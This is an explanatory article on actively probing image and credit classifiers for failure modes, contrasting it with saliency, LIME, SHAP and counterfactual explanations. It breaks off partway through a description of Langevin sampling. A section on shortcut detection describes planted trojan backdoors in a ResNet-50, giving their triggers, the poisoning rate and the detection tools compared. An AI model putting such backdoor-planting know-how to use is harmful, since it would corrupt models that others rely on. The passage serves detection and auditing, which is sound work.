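# Active Probing of Deep Models for Failure Modes

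## What active probing is and how it differs from explanation

Active probing means choosing or generating inputs to find where a trained machine-learning model fails. The tester varies the inputs without changing the model and looks for outputs that break a criterion stated in advance. The models tested are usually image classifiers or models that score the rows of a table, such as loan applications. Engineers use the results to correct a model, and auditors use them to judge one. Post hoc explanation is a related family of techniques for explaining why a model gave a particular output. Newcomers often confuse the two because both are applied to trained models and they share some mathematics.

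### Classifiers, scores and hidden errors

A classifier is a function that maps an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of labels. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels agree well with the correct ones on a set of examples. Probing begins once the parameters are fixed.

An image classifier computes a score $S_c$ for every class $c$ before it returns a label. The softmax formula, $P_c = \exp(S_c) / \sum_k \exp(S_k)$, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and practitioners call the largest the model's confidence. High confidence is weak evidence that the label is right, because the formula only compares the scores with each other. A photograph unlike anything in the training data still gets probabilities that add up to one. A credit model often has a single score $f(x)$ for an applicant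 $x$, and the bank grants the loan if $f(x) \geq t$, where $t$ is a threshold the bank picks. The decision boundary is the set of points where the decision switches.

Developers usually judge a classifier on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the model gets right. Because accuracy is an average, it can be high even when the model fails on most examples of one kind. Suppose a test set for telling wolves from huskies has 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show huskies on snow. If the model is wrong on 45 of those 50 and on 15 of the other 950, its accuracy is 94%, but its error rate is 90% for huskies on snow and under 2% for everything else.

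In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. This is attribute reliance, where the output depends on a property that should not decide it. A test set gathered in the same way as the training photographs would have contained no husky on snow, so it would have shown almost nothing wrong.

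In the same paper, a text classifier scored 94.0% on its own test set but only 57.3% on web pages that the researchers collected separately. A second version, from which they had removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the test set (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse model. These were small models from 2016, but *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) still argues for looking beyond test sets because they can reinforce a dataset's biases and miss failures on unfamiliar inputs.

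A failure is one input on which the model's output breaks the stated criterion. A failure mode is a describable condition under which the model fails more often than it does overall, such as "huskies on snow". *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for testing language models, makes the same distinction between a single failure case and a recurring pattern. An error slice is a group of existing examples that share a property and have a raised error rate. The 50 photographs above are a slice, which is narrower than the failure mode because the failure mode also covers photographs that nobody has taken yet.

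### What four explanation methods compute

A saliency map is computed for one image and one class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and displayed the absolute values as a picture. The brightest pixels are the ones where a small change would move the score most.

LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced in the 2016 paper, divides an image into patches of similar pixels and greys out random selections of them. It records the model's output for each altered copy and fits a linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The patches with the largest weights in the linear model are the explanation. When the bad classifier labelled a husky on snow as a wolf, these were patches of snow.

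SHAP is more common on tables. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output $\phi_0$, reveal the features of one case one at a time, and record how far the expected output shifts at each step. The shifts depend on the order, so they average over all orders. The results add up exactly:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

If the average score is 0.70 and an applicant's score is 0.45, the contributions sum to −0.25. They might be −0.20 for her account balance, −0.07 for her income and +0.02 for her age.

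Counterfactual explanations show an input, as close as possible to the original, that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them for people affected by automated decisions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 a year and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough.

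### Starting from the input, or from the failure

In all four methods, the user starts with an input and asks why the model produced its output. A tester who probes starts with a suspected failure and asks which inputs produce it. With the wolf classifier, a LIME user takes one photograph and learns that snow counted towards "wolf". A tester who suspects that the background matters makes or collects pictures of huskies on snow and wolves on grass, then counts the classifier's errors. An explanation can suggest which failure to test for, but it doesn't measure how often that failure occurs.

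Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Generating Samples to Question Trained Models*, put the second approach into mathematical form, and they set it explicitly against saliency scores and LIME-style surrogate models. Training holds the data fixed and looks for parameters that make a loss small. Their method holds the parameters fixed and looks for data that make a function $G(x)$ small. This function is the probing objective, and the tester designs it to be low for the inputs she wants to find. To find applicants on whom a credit model is undecided, for instance, she can use the distance between the predicted probability and one half:

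$$G(x) = |f(x) - 0.5| + R(x)$$

The term $R(x)$ is an optional penalty, for example on distance from a real applicant.

Kıral and his co-authors ran a search of this kind on a neural network that sorts credit applicants into "good" and "bad". They generated 500 applicants, whose average predicted probability of being "bad" was 0.525, with a standard deviation of 0.017. Many of them had credit histories of about 400 months, a concentration that did not appear in the real data. The generated applicants can be studied statistically as a population, whereas SHAP would have returned one list of contributions for one person. All 500 are cases near the decision boundary, but none is yet a failure, because nobody has said what the right decision on any of them would be.

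In the paper that introduced saliency maps, which explain a network's output on a given image, Simonyan and his co-authors also generated new images. They held the network's parameters fixed, started from a blank image, and altered the pixels until the score for a chosen class was high. The resulting image shows what the network associates with that class. This method falls short of a search for failures because it has no criterion for whether the network's output is correct.

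A collection of explanations is a poor substitute for a search, for two reasons. First, an explanation may hold only for the input it was computed for. Günther and colleagues show that a counterfactual can stop being valid nearby if the decision boundary is complicated, so the refused applicant might still be refused with a balance above $14,000, or the advice might not hold when she is two years older. In their example of a random forest, a common model for tables, moving further in the recommended direction makes the counterfactual invalid again. A failure mode is a claim about a whole region of inputs, which a single explanation can't justify. Second, Casper and colleagues point out that tools that analyse a model on a dataset can only characterise its behaviour on features in that dataset, while methods that construct inputs don't have this limit. Even when the relevant images are available,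 explanation tools have a mixed record of exposing errors.

### "Post hoc" and "probing"

Active probing is a post hoc method, meaning that it happens after training. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) correctly calls its own search for failures "a post-hoc method". Writers sometimes confuse matters by contrasting active probing with "post hoc methods", when the relevant contrast is with explanation.

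"Probing" has a second meaning that causes more confusion, especially in literature searches. In research on the internals of neural networks, a probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to 2016 work by Alain and Bengio, who wanted to know what information a linear classifier could extract from each layer of a frozen model. Others have since turned such probes into monitors that flag risky use. Even a paper with both "probe" and "failure" in its title may be about this technique. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the probe uses activations from two layers to predict whether the network's answer will be correct. Such a probe reads a model's activations on inputs that somebody else has chosen,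 whereas active probing involves choosing the inputs and can work without access to the model's internals. From here on, "probing" means active probing.

### Where the two activities meet

Counterfactual explanations sit on the border, since producing one means generating an input. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, compares them with adversarial examples, which are inputs that resemble real data and that the model gets wrong. One optimisation problem yields both:

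$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{des})$$

The first term keeps the new input $x'$ close to the original $x$, the second pushes the model's output towards a desired answer $y_{des}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some researchers had concluded that the two are the same thing under different names.

Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a model that gives the right answer on every input for which a right answer exists. The model's decision still changes between some inputs, so counterfactuals exist, but there are no adversarial examples because the model is never wrong. A changed decision is therefore not necessarily an error. When the applicant's balance rises from $4,000 to $14,000 and the refusal becomes an approval, the bank may be right both times. Freiesleben also imagines a loan applicant who claims two more pets than she has and gets the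 loan. Nothing about her has changed, so the approval is a failure under any criterion that excludes pets from the decision. The same calculation could produce either change, and only a criterion from outside the model can determine which one is an error.

With images, the calculation mostly returns images that the model misclassifies. Freiesleben attributes this to the vast space of possible pixel patterns. Training photographs occupy only a small region of that space, so the nearest image with a different label tends to lie where the model had no examples to learn from. Some generated inputs have no correct label, because they are unrealistic or experts disagree about them, so a model cannot be wrong about them.

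A model can also fail without changing its decision. If a tester pastes a husky over the wolf in a snowy photograph, the bad classifier still labels the image "wolf". A search for changed decisions would miss that image, although it is the kind of failure the tester wants to find. For probing, counterfactual methods are therefore best regarded as generators that hold most of an input constant and change one attribute. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) builds a series of tests for vision models on that idea.

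### The order of work

Sagar and his co-authors divide the work into discovering failures, summarising them for a person who indicates which ones matter, and fine-tuning the model to make those less likely. A fuller sequence has five steps, with confirmation and the final check as separate steps.

1. State the criterion. The tester writes down what counts as a failure and names the oracle, which is whatever supplies the correct answer: a person, a rule, a simulator or another model. In the definition that Sagar and colleagues use, the model fails when the gap between the score of the output a human specified and the score of its own output exceeds a set tolerance. For the wolf classifier, a person who can tell the animals apart is enough. Credit is harder, because nobody can observe whether an invented applicant would have repaid. A rule such as "changing only the number of pets must not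 change the decision" gets round this.

2. Generate inputs. A generator, such as a diffusion model, a decoder or a renderer, produces candidates, and the probing objective steers the search. A plausibility constraint keeps the candidates close to what the model could meet in use. Kıral and colleagues warn that, because features depend on one another, their own method can produce samples that represent the data poorly; a 25-year-old with a 400-month credit history would be an obvious case. Where each test costs money or labelling time, the tester can choose the next input in the light of earlier results.

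3. Group the failures and confirm the pattern. The tester looks for a condition that the failures share, then measures the error rate under that condition on a confirmation set, meaning fresh examples that played no part in the search. The inputs from step 2 cannot serve here. The search selected them for failing, so their error rate is high by construction. For the wolf classifier, new photographs of huskies on snow and on grass would settle the question.

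4. Correct the model. A targeted correction is a change meant to remove one failure mode and leave other behaviour as it was, without full retraining. For the wolf classifier it might be a short round of further training on huskies photographed in snow. For the credit model it might be a rule applied to the output.

5. Check the result. The tester measures the error rate on new examples of the failure mode, since the model may simply have absorbed the ones used for the correction. She also looks for side effects, which are changes in behaviour outside the failure mode. A classifier that has just seen many huskies on snow may start to label wolves on snow as huskies, and a test on huskies alone would count that as a complete success.

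## What explanation tools reveal about failures and what they miss

Whether saliency maps or SHAP scores can replace a search for a model's failures depends on what an engineer wants from them. She might want a warning that a particular decision is wrong, a sign of a shortcut nobody suspected, or help finding the bug that makes the model misbehave. The evidence is most negative for warnings about single decisions. It is most encouraging for helping a person find a bug, but it is also weakest there.

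### Flagging a single wrong decision

A classifier trained at one hospital often does worse at another, and it makes many of its errors with confidence scores as high as those for its correct answers. The usual safeguard is to show a saliency map beside each prediction, in the hope that a doctor will notice when the highlighted area makes no sense. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps contain signs of these errors.

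They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates all of them to one another. They tested both on 25,554 X-rays from three sites: the NIH, Stanford Hospital, and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, each model decided whether to flag each of up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. A model flags a finding when its predicted probability passes a threshold tuned on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

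The main explanation method was Grad-CAM. It takes the last grid of features that the network computes, weights each feature by its effect on the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap. Chapagai and colleagues reduced each heatmap to one number, its anatomical enrichment. They outlined the chest automatically as a region $R$ and computed

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap inside } R}{\text{share of the image that } R \text{ covers}}$$

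If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 93% of the heatmap, $E$ is 1.55. A heatmap spread evenly over the image scores 1. Dividing by the chest's area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, which would change its raw share of the heatmap even if the model behaved identically.

The rival signal was the decision margin, the distance between the model's log-odds for a finding and the log-odds at the threshold. A flag that barely passes has a small margin. The researchers compared the two signals by their AUROC for detecting errors, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for DenseNet-121 were:

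| Site | Flags that were wrong | AUROC of enrichment | AUROC of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For the transformer at the NIH, enrichment scored 0.524 and the margin scored 0.660. Enrichment stayed close to chance at the other two sites. The margin isn't a strong signal either, but it was better everywhere and takes almost no computation.

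Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether enrichment, though a weak signal alone, improves a combined error detector. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, using the margin and the agreement between the model's outputs on an X-ray and on its mirror image, with or without enrichment. For both models at every site, the confidence intervals exclude an AUROC gain above 0.011 from adding enrichment.

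In Hanoi, enrichment made the DenseNet detector worse by 0.023. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted formula treated high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, high enrichment was associated with correct flags, so the formula had the wrong sign. Refitting it on local labels corrected the sign, but the gain of 0.009 was still indistinguishable from zero. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar reversal on smaller samples, so the problem is not specific to Grad-CAM. Within single findings, though, enrichment was close to chance at both sites, and most of the reversal probably comes from a different mix of findings. This explanation is of little use to a hospital, because it can't know its mix of findings and errors in advance.

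It isn't hard to see why plausible maps accompany wrong flags. A false alarm for pneumonia usually rests on something in the lungs that resembles pneumonia, so the heatmap highlights the lungs, as it would for a correct flag. For DenseNet-121 there is also an exact identity. If $M_c$ is the heatmap for class $c$ before the removal of negative values, then

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

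where $u$ and $v$ index the cells of an $H \times W$ grid, $z_c$ is the class score and $b_c$ is a constant. The heatmap is the class score spread out over the picture, and so it can't serve as an independent second opinion. Enrichment does add something to the score, namely where the evidence lies, and for flags it was almost uncorrelated with the margin. The location just had little to do with whether the flag was right.

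Missed findings were the one partial exception. When a model missed a finding, its heatmap for that finding tended to be more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was absent, because the evidence in missed cases is often strong but just below the threshold. The margin already captures most of this effect, but with labels from the new site, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 (DenseNet) and 0.052 (transformer) at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi.

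The study tests less than its title might suggest. The researchers ran no trial with radiologists, who might notice things that $E$ leaves out. A highlighted pacemaker, for example, counts as plausible because it lies inside the chest. They also scored decisions one at a time and did not search for groups of errors that share a property, although their data contain a clear example. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but 0.8% at Stanford, a gap that can be found immediately by counting errors on labelled images.

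### Revealing an unknown shortcut

Researchers can test whether a tool reveals shortcuts by planting one in a model, so that they know what the tool should find. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto a sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network on these images. The network distinguished empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers then applied 15 attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Most of the resulting maps showed that the background mattered. On a similarity index where identical images score 1, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a reference map of the background. Against a stricter reference that treats the whole background as equally important,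 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.1.

The same methods did worse on other bugs. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled image looked much the same whether the network had trained on the wrong label or the right one. When they randomised the upper layers of another network, erasing everything those layers had learned, several methods still produced nearly the same maps.

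Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With three kinds of map, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the background shortcut, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong, which they could have seen without a map.

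In that experiment, the shortcut was plainly visible in the images people inspected. An engineer who doesn't know about a shortcut may never look at an image that contains it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder case with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They tied one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images the model had put in other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the tied class. They labeled a model a shortcut model if the rate was above 85%, and normal if the rate was below 10% for every signal. This check is a small active probe that gave them the ground truth for judging the explanations, but it requires knowing which signal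 to add.

On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the maps from shortcut models did highlight it, and their similarity to an ideal map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. But maps from normal models also highlighted the tag, so a highlighted artefact doesn't prove that the model relies on it. When the signal was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even on images that contained it.

The paper's measure for the unknown case is harder to interpret. The researchers compared maps from shortcut and normal models on images without the signal, reasoning that if the maps look alike, nothing will alert the user. For three of the four methods, the similarity in the tag experiments was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is about "weak" on the paper's scale. The maps did differ, but the similarity score doesn't measure whether a person would recognise the faulty model.

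Their study of 200 people is better evidence. Participants who were not warned about shortcuts gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 out of 5 with each of three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant without leading them to reject the model. Among warned participants, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines beforehand, so it can only test for a shortcut somebody has already thought of.

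Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is often there even if people can't see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones on simple images, including a set of synthetic shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it. On the shapes, it correctly classified 72% to 83% of heatmaps from unseen models, where guessing would give 50%. It also did well on many images that did not contain the signal. But it had learned from 70 models with the same shortcut, which an engineer facing an unknown shortcut would not have. The result is a reason for researchers to build better readers of explanations, but engineers can't yet use the method to find unknown shortcuts.

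Casper and colleagues made the most relevant comparison for active probing because they tested attribution methods alongside tools that generate inputs. In 2023 they planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong label. The network labeled photographs "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time when a smiley emoji was pasted in, and "cicada" 30.8% of the time when the scene already contained a fork. Altering one training image in 3,000 was enough to plant the emoji trojan. Together, the trojans lowered accuracy on clean images by only 2.9 percentage points, so they would have been hard to detect with an ordinary test set.

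One study tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a pasted trigger, and measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's location. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using the model.

Feature-synthesis tools work without images that contain the trigger. They search for a patch or texture that makes the network give a chosen label, and people then try to recognise the trigger in the result. The most successful of the seven existing tools adjusts the internal code of an image generator until its patch produces the label on many different photographs. Casper and colleagues conclude that these tools achieved more than the attribution methods with less information, though with much room for improvement. But they judged attribution maps by location and synthesised images by whether people could name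 the trigger, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. They also told the tools which label to aim for, whereas somebody testing an ordinary model doesn't know which of the 1,000 labels is faulty. A synthesised patch may also work through patterns that people can't see or describe, so any trigger it seems to show still needs to be tested with natural images.

All these shortcut experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and use networks from that time. The researchers also planted the defects, which are probably cleaner than those a model picks up by accident. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, so a method that misses a trojan is unlikely to do better on a natural shortcut that the network has learned less strongly.

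### Helping a person find a bug

People in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments judged whether a model was fit for use. Engineers usually have more time with a model and more information about it than those participants did. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a classifier for ten bird species, which they were told an intern had left behind. The researchers had chosen the training photographs so that the model would fail in particular ways. For example, every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, and the pine grosbeaks were red males, although the females are yellow.

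The participants had a table of which species the model confused with which, saliency maps for single images, and statistics on the features associated with each class. To produce the statistics, crowd workers described what the maps highlighted, and software then looked for combinations of features that went with particular predictions. The participants could also search for all images with a given feature.

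Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs, and the average was 3.5 bugs with a suitable correction. Some corrections were specific, such as splitting the pine grosbeaks into separate classes for males and females. People with little experience of computer vision found fewer bugs, and some did not know where to start. Three experienced participants found fewer than two each, mostly because they did not look for bugs by studying a model's features. The study had no control group without explanations, so it can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the table of confusions.

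Participants rarely thought to look for cases where the model was right for the wrong reason, such as recognising a hooded merganser by the water around it, unless the researchers nudged them. Some noticed such cases by luck while investigating a visible error. Others formed a hypothesis from very few images and never checked it. One participant decided that the model relied too much on colour in general, found support for this everywhere they looked, and stopped searching for other bugs.

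Participants also struggled to explain why the model had labelled one lesser goldfinch a hairy woodpecker. Only two proposed a plausible cause, and the rest said they had no similar failures to compare it with. A generator could have supplied them. In earlier interviews, a few practitioners had wanted to alter images, for instance by removing a cactus, and see how the prediction changed. Balayn and colleagues judged this too complex to set up and offered a search through existing images instead.

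### Faulty methods and wrong questions

Some of these poor results come from defects in the methods. Others come from using a method to find something it doesn't measure, and a better version of the same method would not help.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics reported brain regions that responded to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran so many tests without correcting for chance. The paper argues that explanations of neural networks need a similar control. One simple version applies the method to a network with random weights and checks whether an explanation still appears. The paper also separates four kinds of failure:

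- The explanation varies with the sample or the random seed.
- Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The quantity measured isn't the one that the claim is about.

If maps barely change when an experimenter randomises a network's upper layers, as in the 2020 experiments, they fail the control, and the explanation method is at fault. The chest X-ray maps passed a similar test. After Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer, the new Grad-CAM maps had an average correlation with the old ones of only 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer, so the maps did depend on what the networks had learned. They failed to flag errors because the location of the evidence doesn't show whether the decision is right, which is the last kind of failure on the list.

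*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between attribution methods to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. These assumptions can matter a lot in SHAP. Suppose a credit model gives a score of 1 for high income and 0 for low income, and ignores the applicant's account balance. Income and balance are always both high or both low, and each case is equally common. The average score is 0.5, so the SHAP contributions for an applicant with both high must add up to 0.5.

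One version of SHAP fills in a hidden feature with values drawn from other applicants, regardless of which values have already been revealed. Revealing the balance then doesn't change the prediction, so income gets 0.5 and the balance gets 0. Another version fills in only values that fit the revealed ones. A high balance now implies a high income, so whichever feature is revealed first gets the full 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

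Both calculations are correct, but the second would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the balance. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference, and that these become causal effects only under further assumptions. A tester can measure the balance's effect on the model directly by lowering the balance while holding income fixed, and she will find that the score stays the same. This test requires a combination that never occurs in the data, high income with a low balance.

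Choosing a better explanation method helps only to a limited extent. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### What explanations are good for

Debugging is only one use of explanations. The refused loan applicant in the counterfactual example wants to know what she could change, and doesn't need an estimate of the bank's error rate. Developers can also correct a model by training it to have better explanations. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a hospital could track heatmaps in bulk to detect when its images differ from the training data, although it could not tell from a shift in the maps whether the model's decisions had become worse.

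Explanations are most useful to a tester as a source of hypotheses about what a model responds to, such as the snow in the wolf photographs or the cactus behind the woodpecker. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its framework because the work is meant to generate hypotheses. A wrong hypothesis does little harm as long as somebody checks it, but several participants in Balayn and colleagues' study did not check theirs.

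Explanations can also support a suspicion about a visible artefact. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain the suspected artefact, and for the class tied to it. Because normal models produced false alarms under the same conditions, a highlighted hospital tag should lead to a further test, such as adding the tag to other X-rays, as they did. If hardly any predictions switch, the map was probably a false alarm.

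## Choosing the failure criterion, the labels and the search objective

Adding a hospital tag to an X-ray is an easy probe to judge because the tag doesn't change the bones, so the correct answer stays the same. Most probes are harder to judge. Before searching, the tester must decide what counts as a failure, which parts of an input may vary, what keeps the inputs plausible, who supplies the correct answers, and how many times she can run the model. She then turns these decisions into a function that a computer can minimise.

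### The criterion and the inputs

A bank could object to a credit model because it refuses people who would have repaid, changes its decision when only the applicant's sex changes, or lowers the score when income rises and everything else stays the same. The bank probably cares most about the first failure, but it can't check for it with an invented applicant, who has no repayment record. It can check for the other two with only the model and a rule, but these checks cover less, since a model could pass both and still refuse thousands of reliable borrowers.

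For an image classifier, the obvious criterion is a wrong label. A tester may prefer to count only confident errors, because a person often reviews the uncertain cases. In their paper on *BAYES-TREX*, a method for finding inputs that produce a chosen confidence, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) set the threshold at 85% when they looked for confident errors in test sets. A tester who doesn't choose the threshold before the search can lower it afterward until some input counts as a failure.

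The criterion largely determines which inputs may vary. A tester who wants to know whether sex affects a credit decision changes sex and holds the other features fixed, while one looking for errors among women fixes sex and varies the rest. Kıral and colleagues handle fixed features by searching over a smaller set of variables $z$ and passing them through a function $\varphi(z)$ that fills in the remaining values. For images, $\varphi$ can be a decoder, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a picture. The search is then limited to pictures the decoder can produce, which excludes most meaningless pixel patterns.

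The simplest plausibility constraint keeps each feature within the range found in the data, as Kıral and his co-authors do. This still allows unusual combinations of values, and groups of inputs that don't resemble the real data overall. In one of their experiments, 50 generated wines had an average ash content of 1.83, while the three real classes averaged between 2.44 and 2.46. Rules that link columns, such as a limit on credit history given age, exclude some impossible rows. With images, the tester also risks counting errors on pictures that experts can't confidently label, which *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) classes as invalid inputs.

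### Who supplies the correct answer

In software engineering, a "test oracle" is the specification that determines whether a test case passes. The 2024 survey *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* describes finding a generic oracle as an open problem. Specifying an oracle is harder for a classifier than for most programs, because people train classifiers for tasks they can't write down as rules. Testers work around this problem in five main ways.

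The tester can start from an image with a known label, make a small change that shouldn't affect the label, and keep the label. This takes little effort, but it fails when the change alters the object. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) counts a misclassification whenever the predicted label differs from the original image's label, so it has people check whether that label still fits the generated image.

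*DILLEMA* (2025) alters images with a language model and a diffusion model, and reports that human evaluators judged over 99.7% of its altered ImageNet images to have kept their labels. Even a 0.3% error rate can matter, because the search can count a correct prediction as a failure when the original label no longer fits the image. Suppose a classifier disagrees with the original label on 200 of 10,000 altered images. If 30 of the 10,000 no longer show the original object and the classifier labels all 30 correctly, 15% of the apparent failures are false alarms.

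**Human labelling.** People can judge images that have no original label, but they are slow and make mistakes, which also accumulate among the apparent failures. Booth and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found 84 test images that it had confidently misclassified. After relabelling the images by hand, they concluded that 60 of the 84 were errors in the dataset. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, 42 of the 93 cases they checked were dataset errors.

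**A simulator** that renders each scene from a list of objects supplies an exact label with every image. Booth and her co-authors used CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and none of the confident errors they found came from mislabelling. However, the label describes the list of objects, so it includes a sphere even when a cube completely hides it. A failure on rendered images may also depend on lighting or textures that real photographs lack.

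A **metamorphic relation** states how a model's output should respond to a given change in its input. According to *A Roadmap for Software Testing in Open Collaborative Development Environments* (2024), the output should either stay the same or change in an expected way. For example, adding pets to a loan application should not change the decision, and a higher income should not reduce the score. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. If the outputs violate a valid relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the tester can't tell which from the relation alone. Both outputs may also be wrong when they satisfy the relation, as a model that refuses every applicant would pass both of these tests.

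**Disagreement between models.** Two models that give different labels to an input can't both be right, so comparing a model with a second one is an easy way to find suspected errors. The comparison misses cases where both make the same mistake, which is common among models trained on the same data. Kıral and his co-authors trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, on credit data from the company FICO. The models were right on 71.8% and 70.5% of test cases and agreed on 94.5%. With only two possible labels, exactly one model is wrong wherever they disagree, so these figures imply that both were wrong on about 26% of the cases. A tester who checked only the 5.5% where they disagreed would have missed most of either model's errors.

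### From a question to a distribution

For a single trained model, Kıral and his co-authors write the probing objective as

$$G(x) = \ell\big(f(x), \hat y(x)\big) + R(x)$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the output the tester wants to see, $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from it, and $R(x)$ is the penalty, as before. If $\hat y$ is a constant, the search looks for inputs that the model gives a particular label or score. If it comes from another model, the search can look for disagreements.

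The simplest way to use $G$ would be to find the input that minimises it. That produces one input, which may be a freak. Kıral and his co-authors look for a whole distribution $p$ over inputs, which balances a low average $G$ against variety:

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_p[G] - \tau H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and the temperature $\tau > 0$ sets the value placed on variety. The solution is the Gibbs distribution

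$$p^*(x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{G(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

An input whose $G$ is lower than another's by $\tau$ has $e \approx 2.7$ times the density. Samples concentrate near the minima of $G$ at low temperatures and spread out at high temperatures.

Some searches also need limits on the inputs for the formula to define a distribution. The objective $|f(x) - 0.5|$ cannot exceed 0.5, so $\exp(-G/\tau)$ never falls below a fixed positive number, and its total over an unlimited space is infinite. Limits on the features solve this, but a tester with many features should still check that the samples are relevant to her question. With $\tau = 0.1$, an input with probability 0 or 1 has $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of the density of an input exactly on the boundary. If such inputs fill several hundred times as much of the space as inputs near the boundary, most samples will have probabilities near 0 or 1.

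### Langevin sampling

We usually can't write down the distribution $p^*$ for a neural network, but we can sample from it by taking many small steps. Each step of Langevin sampling moves downhill on $G$ and adds noise, which keeps the sampler exploring instead of settling at a minimum.

1. From the current input $x_t$, compute the gradient $\nabla G(x_t)$, the direction in which $G$ rises fastest.
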